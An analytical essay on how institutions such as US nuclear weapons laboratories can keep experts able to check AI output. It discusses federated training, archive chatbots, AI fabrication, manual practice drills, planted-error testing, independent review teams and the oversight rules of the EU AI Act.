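The weapons laboratories have begun to try AI for keeping knowledge, which is a separate job from checking. Commercial language models often give poor answers about the laboratories' work because the relevant documents aren't on the internet. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore also can't easily share their data with one another. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes Chandler, a joint prototype that the laboratories trained without pooling their data. insideHPC published the announcement in December 2025 as *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model*.

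Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own documents. This changes the copy's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Software then collects the weights from all three laboratories, averages them and sends the resulting model back for another round. If one weight has become 0.2 at Sandia, 0.3 at Los Alamos and 0.7 at Livermore, a simple average gives 0.4. After several rounds, the model has learned something from all three collections, although no laboratory has seen the others' files.

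The claim that models can absorb more than anyone could read is true even at this early stage. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, reports that Sandia's first set of its own data came to about 150 million tokens, or fragments of words. Reading that much would take a person about four years, working full-time at 250 words a minute. The researchers also practised training on about 2 billion tokens of recent scientific papers, which would take the same person more than fifty years to read.

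However, a model that has absorbed a document may not answer questions about it accurately. At the time of Carlson's slides, Chandler handled only text, and the slides list equations, figures and references in the scientific papers as sources of difficulty. In weapons physics, the equations may be the most important part of a paper. Neither Carlson nor Sandia Lab News gives a score for how accurately the model answers technical questions.

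The laboratories also want the model to understand the shared data without memorising or reproducing it. This makes sense for protecting secrets, but an engineer who asks an archive about a tolerance needs the exact figure. A joint model could also weaken the reviews Livermore and Los Alamos do of each other's work, because both could inherit the same mistake if they rely on Chandler for the same background facts.

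### What an archive tool can hold

A chat tool that searches stored documents avoids the problem of exact figures. *Demonstrating the cutting-edge capabilities of LLMs*, a set of slides by Maestas from around early 2024, describes one such tool at Sandia, called ATLAS. It searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The slides list knowledge transfer and training new staff as potential uses. They also mention a separate project, IRIS, a "Virtual Subject Matter Expert".

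Such tools can hold reports, computer code and transcripts of interviews with people about to retire. They improve on a filing cabinet because a newcomer can ask a question in plain words without knowing that the right document exists. A search could turn up a remark that a designer made in passing thirty years earlier. A model might also find a pattern that no employee had noticed, such as every bad batch of a material coming from the same supplier.

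But it could notice this only if somebody had recorded the suppliers. Details that nobody thought important, like the impurity in Fogbank, would be missing from the records, and so would any practice that people never put into words.

Gaps are also harder to notice in a chat tool than in a filing cabinet, where a missing report leaves an empty folder. A language model may fill the gap by making something up, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models present fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. Being able to open the source helps if the reader knows enough to judge whether it supports the answer.

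Readers who know the subject can sometimes correct a slip easily. In an example on Maestas's slides, a user asks another tool for the area of a circle with radius 10, and its final answer is that "the radius is 314.159". The number is the correct area, mislabeled as the radius. Anyone who remembers school geometry will correct this without much thought, but correcting the same kind of slip in a document about plutonium would take a reader who knows about plutonium.

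### Could AI gain skill of its own?

The best argument that AI can overcome the limits of archives is that a model doesn't need to inherit people's tacit knowledge, because it can acquire its own by practice. Google DeepMind's hurricane model has predicted storm tracks better than the official forecasts, though nobody wrote down for it how an experienced forecaster reads a storm. Its skill is stored in millions of numbers that people can't translate into rules, much as a forecaster's habits are hard to describe.

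Machines can learn from experiments too. Ding and colleagues write that a robot called Adam, reported in 2009, was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. In 2020, another robot varied ten factors at once to search for better light-driven catalysts. A robot that works day and night could gain more experience of some procedures in a year than an apprentice gets in ten.

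So far, few AI research systems have learned from the world in this way. Ding and colleagues looked at nine that could run the whole cycle of research without people. Seven only reran their own procedures, and for another, the developers claimed success without an outside check. Only the ninth, which predates today's language-model agents, included an externally validated measurement in its cycle. The survey mainly covers computing research, though, so it may be of little use in judging how fast laboratory robots are improving.

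Where experiments are too expensive or impossible, a model would have to practise in simulations. According to Carlson, the weapons laboratories are reusing Chandler's training method for models of the equations that govern physical systems. A model trained on a million simulated implosions would predict the simulation's results extremely well, but if the simulation used the wrong equation for a material, more runs wouldn't reveal the error. The reply therefore works best in fields where mistakes quickly show up in practice, which are also the fields where losing human experts is least dangerous.

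### When is AI like a calculator?

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it is acceptable for people to lose their speed at mental arithmetic because calculators are highly reliable, arithmetic is a narrow skill, and the stakes of an error are usually low. In critical science the stakes are high by definition, so the safety of handing work to AI depends more on whether a failure becomes visible before it does harm.

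Calculators do fairly well on this too. A wrong number looks just like a right one, but anyone can repeat the sum on another machine. Most mistakes come from pressing the wrong key, and people who have given up long division can still often notice them by estimating the answer, which is a simpler skill.

Some scientific tasks resemble arithmetic in these ways and others don't:

| Task | Is it well defined? | Is AI or other software reliable at it? | Does failure show in time? |
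|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the steps of a formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, other checkers can repeat it |
| Forecasting ordinary weather | Yes | Mostly | Yes, within days |
| Predicting the shape of a typical protein | Yes | Mostly | Often, if someone does an experiment |
| Setting up a simulation from a written request | Only if an expert specifies the physics | Not yet | Often not |
| Reviewing a paper for errors | Partly | Not yet | Often not |
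| Choosing an equation for a new warhead material | No | Nobody knows | Perhaps never |

For tasks like the first two, an institution can reasonably let the manual skill fade, as long as some people still understand what the answer means. Protein prediction nearly belongs in this group, except for proteins that switch between shapes.

The calculator comparison fails for the last three tasks, at least for now. Better models may soon make the answers in the third column more favourable, perhaps for all of these tasks, but they can do less to change those in the fourth column. However good the AI becomes, a wrong equation for a warhead will stay hidden until somebody does an experiment that can expose it.

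## What can institutions do to stay able to check?

Checking an AI's work takes people who can think of experiments that would expose its errors. Scientists used to learn this skill from ordinary work, so once AI does that work, their employers have to provide the practice deliberately. Airlines have faced this problem for decades, and their most obvious remedy is to have pilots switch off the autopilot occasionally.

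### Practice without the tool

Airline pilots fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually takeoff and landing. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages US airlines to let pilots occasionally hand-fly entire departures and arrivals, and possibly a whole flight. The captain decides when, depending on the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. The guidance advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number, so even in aviation it isn't clear how much practice is enough.

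This guidance is voluntary, but US rules require some manual flying practice in training. Pilots must recover from a stall, take off with a simulated engine failure and fly without reliable airspeed readings, a problem similar to one of the failures in the 747 experiment. The FAA also warns that many of the standard exercises don't show pilots' real skill because pilots know them too well. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

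EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is more cautious. According to its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA wants airlines to use flight data to check whether hand flying makes flights less precise, and to weigh that against the benefit of practice. Practising with passengers on board carries a safety risk as well as a financial cost.

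The evidence for all this is weaker than one might expect. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory, cites a survey of 5,650 respondents which concluded that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice, but this evidence is mostly opinion. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, cites the 747 study as concluding that thinking skills "erode quickly if not practiced". But that study didn't measure how anyone's skill had changed.

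Hospitals and laboratories could hold AI-free sessions too, but the evidence from colonoscopy studies on whether these work is mixed. Doctors in both Poland and Japan kept doing some examinations without AI, but only the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell. If the Polish drop was a real loss of skill, working without AI isn't enough when nobody tells doctors what they missed.

Scientists can practise their skills more safely than pilots can. A physicist could redo a calculation that AI has already finished, working by hand without looking at the AI's work, and then compare the two results. This takes time but puts nobody at risk, and any disagreement is worth investigating, whichever result was right.

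### Judgement before advice

A cheaper measure is to have experts write down their own answer before they see the AI's. They get some practice on every case, and the institution gets a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them.

In an online experiment with 199 people, published in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making users think before accepting advice, including having them decide first. Together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with showing them explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff may look for ways around them. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who don't enjoy it are more likely to rely too much on AI, so the people who most need these designs may benefit least from them.

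Answering first doesn't reliably protect people. Physicians who had already answered on their own still often accepted a language model's wrong answers when those answers cited a source, and the data science students who wrote their own hints first did no better on a later test. The record is perhaps the more dependable benefit, because a manager who has both answers can count how often an expert abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

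Before reading an AI's 208-page licence chapter, a reviewer could spend an hour listing the ways the reactor might fail and the rough size of the main numbers. Nobody can write their own version of the whole chapter first, but even this list might reveal omissions that the reviewer couldn't detect from the AI's chapter alone.

Some AI systems divide the work in the opposite way. *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* (Noble, 2026) describes "learning to defer", in which the AI does the task and passes a case to a person only when it is unsure. This saves a lot of time, but people would never see the errors the AI made confidently, or the ordinary cases that teach them what normal looks like.

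### Planted errors

Airport security software tests whether screeners are still paying attention by adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns straight afterwards whether they spotted it. The supervisor gets a detection rate for each screener, which could not be measured from real weapons because they are so rare.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Planted errors make faults less rare, so they may keep reviewers alert as well as measuring how many errors they catch. This benefit should matter more as AI gets more accurate and its real errors become rarer.

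A laboratory could do the same with simulations. Song and colleagues used deliberate changes to test their program, and the same kind of changes could test human reviewers. An administrator would slip a few altered files into the normal queue and keep a sealed list of them.

The results can also give an estimate of how many real errors remain. Software engineers call this error seeding:

estimated real errors = real errors found × errors planted / planted errors found

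If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors and 6 real ones, the estimated total is 6 × 20 / 12 = 10 real errors, so they have missed about 4. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. An administrator can easily change a coefficient, but it takes an expert to devise a plausible omission, and omissions are often more dangerous. A detection rate based on changed coefficients will therefore probably be too high.

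Small samples are another problem. Finding 12 of 20 gives a detection rate of 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. Finding 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50 to 69 per cent. A small office would have to pool several years of results to get a sample that large, and its staff may have changed by then.

Planting errors takes up reviewers' time, but the main danger is that one escapes into real use. The software that releases results should block any file on the sealed list until somebody has restored the original. Staff may also resent being tested in secret, especially if managers use the scores to punish people. Still, it is hard to think of a better direct measure of overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as something people do, distinct from how much they trust a machine, so a survey about trust could easily miss it.

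### Independent second teams

The annual warhead assessment relies on a second laboratory to challenge the first. Miller points out that their independence is limited because there may be several assessments of the stockpile, but there is "only one set of data". If a measurement in that data is wrong, both teams will start from the same mistake.

If both teams used the same AI model, their work would be even less independent, so the second team should at least use a different model, and preferably do its first rough calculation without AI.

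A full second team roughly doubles the cost of the expert work, which few institutions will accept for everything. Institutions could use one only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as approving a new material. Smaller institutions could exchange reviewers, with each one's staff serving as the other's second team. This requires travel and sharing some confidential information, but it gives experts at both places more cases to learn from.

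### Known results and whole projects

Institutions can also keep asking newcomers to reproduce known results, even when AI could do it faster. The experiment by Shen and Tamkin gives this some indirect support, but nobody seems to have followed young scientists trained this way to see how well they later check AI's work.

Trainees can cheat on the exercise more easily with AI, because any published answer may be in a model's training data. Supervisors can use unpublished results or change the problem slightly, and ask the trainee to explain where a first attempt went wrong. Institutions that hold the code and data can also set exercises that outsiders can't. Noble writes that journal reviewers can't verify AI models by reproducing them and have to trust the descriptions in the paper.

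Experienced staff need larger exercises, because some errors appear only when the parts of a project are combined. A 2015 law required NNSA to set up a Stockpile Responsiveness Program, in which staff exercise the skills needed to conceive, design, build and certify nuclear weapons, and pass those skills on to newer colleagues. Aires Tide, the test vehicle that Sandia designed, built and dropped from a balloon, is an example of a short project of this kind, though it wasn't a complete warhead.

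Miller describes how quickly people once went through such a cycle. In 1974 he joined a group designing one stage of the B77 bomb. The first design didn't perform as expected, so he took over the group, and within about four months it had designed, built and successfully tested a completely new one. Few exercises could teach designers as much as seeing their design fail and having to replace it.

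Such exercises are expensive, and they compete with real work for workshops. According to Miller, the factories that produce weapon parts are fragile and slow, and a bottleneck for the whole enterprise. Exercises that end with a computer simulation are cheaper, but they leave out the machinists and can't show whether the simulation is wrong. There is little public evidence on whether designers who take part in the NNSA programme become better at catching errors.

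### Asking experts before they leave

Interviewing retiring experts costs little compared with training their successors. Interviews work best when the interviewer asks about particular incidents, because experts often can't state their rules but can remember what made them suspicious in a given case. In a 1993 study, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this method with nurses who cared for newborns. Some of the signs of infection the nurses described weren't in the medical literature at the time.

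A weapons laboratory could record a designer reviewing old simulation results with a younger colleague, who guesses which ones look wrong before the designer answers. The recording would preserve some of the designer's reasons, and the colleague would get practice that no archive can provide. This has to happen while the designer still has time for it, preferably years before retirement.

Even a good interview captures only what the expert has noticed, so interviews wouldn't have revealed the impurity in Fogbank. Keeping samples of old materials alongside the recordings would help, since a later scientist can measure things that nobody thought to ask about.

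### How to measure checking capacity

An institution can track its ability to check AI's work with four figures: the share of planted errors it catches, the share of output that people review, the number of people who can do the task unaided, and the time it takes to replace one of them. It should count the people who can work unaided by giving them a practical test without AI, because job titles and degrees don't show who can still do the task.

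None of the figures means much alone. Here are three invented offices with the same kind of work:

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on planted errors | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Share of output reviewed | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Share of all errors caught | 72% | 8% | 36% |
| People able to do the task unaided | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Time to replace one person | 8 years | 2 years | 2 years |

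If staff choose outputs to review at random, the share of errors they catch is the share of outputs reviewed times the detection rate. The share caught is the part of the earlier missed-error formula that reviewers control.

Office B has skilled people but gives them too little time, so it needs more review hours or less AI output. Office C reviews nearly everything but misses most of the errors. Its manager should first give the reviewers work with planted errors and no deadline. If they find 80 per cent of the errors, they were rushing before, but if they still find only 40 per cent, they need training. All 12 may need it despite having passed the practical test, because doing a task and checking it are different skills.

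Office A has the best results today but the worst prospects. If one of its two experts leaves and the other can't take on more work, the share reviewed falls to 45 per cent and the share of errors caught to 36 per cent. If both will retire within five years, their replacements should have started training three years ago. A manager who looked only at errors caught would send money to the other two offices.

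The figures need regular updating. Somebody outside the office should run the tests, because a manager whose bonus depends on the detection rate will be tempted to plant easy errors.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep competent checkers. *Article 26* requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Article 14* requires the systems' makers to enable overseers to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people from a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement.

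These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

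The same regulation weakened a duty, already in force, for companies to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Companies must now take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Staff who understand how AI works also still need to know about reactors.

Much critical science falls outside the Act. *Article 2 Scope*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the exemptions for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and for AI developed solely for scientific research. A general chatbot doesn't qualify for the research exemption just because a scientist uses it, but the oversight duties would apply only if its use counted as high-risk.

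*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that overseers should override the system's decisions when necessary. The two articles on oversight don't set a minimum detection rate or limit how much output one person may oversee. Aviation rules are more concrete and list manoeuvres that pilots must fly by hand. A regulator could similarly require reviewers to find planted errors or do a sample task unaided, which would be much easier to check than "necessary competence".

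### Do these measures cancel the savings?

These measures use some of the expert time that institutions adopted AI to save, and how much depends on the measure. Suppose a job takes an expert 100 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI. Ten jobs with AI take 200 hours instead of 1,000. If the expert does one of the ten by hand, the total rises to 280 hours, which still saves 72 per cent. If the expert also spends five hours forming an independent judgement before each of the other nine, the total is 325 hours, which still saves about two-thirds.

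People don't need more practice just because the AI does more jobs, so an institution could set a fixed amount of practice for each expert instead of a share of all jobs. If a job takes 100 hours by hand, having five experts each do two a year takes 1,000 hours, or roughly an eighth of their working time, whether the AI does a hundred other jobs or ten thousand. Doing a fixed share by hand adds proportionally more time as AI gets faster. If each AI job took one hour, doing one in ten by hand would raise the total for ten jobs from 10 hours to 109.

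The objection is much stronger if the savings were supposed to come from dismissing the experts. Regular exercises can't help an office with nobody left to take part. Such an office should include the cost of a few experts in the price of the AI. If the project is then no longer worthwhile, it only looked cheap because its budget left out the cost of checking.

Protecting every skill would be wasteful, however. Protecting only some of them makes more sense when AI is reliable at most of the work, its mistakes there show up quickly, and only a few judgements could cause a disaster if wrong. A nuclear regulator could let AI handle cross-references and formatting while keeping a group of reviewers who can work out unaided how a reactor might fail. Some skills can also disappear from daily work but stay in training. Experienced designers may never need to prepare a simulation's input by hand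 again, but beginners might still learn from doing it for a few months.

It is hard to know which skills to keep, since the builders of the TEA laser were often wrong about which details mattered. Before letting a skill go, managers should ask both the specialist and the people who depend on that specialist. If they are still unsure, they can keep two people in practice for a few years and record how often colleagues bring them questions that the AI answered badly.
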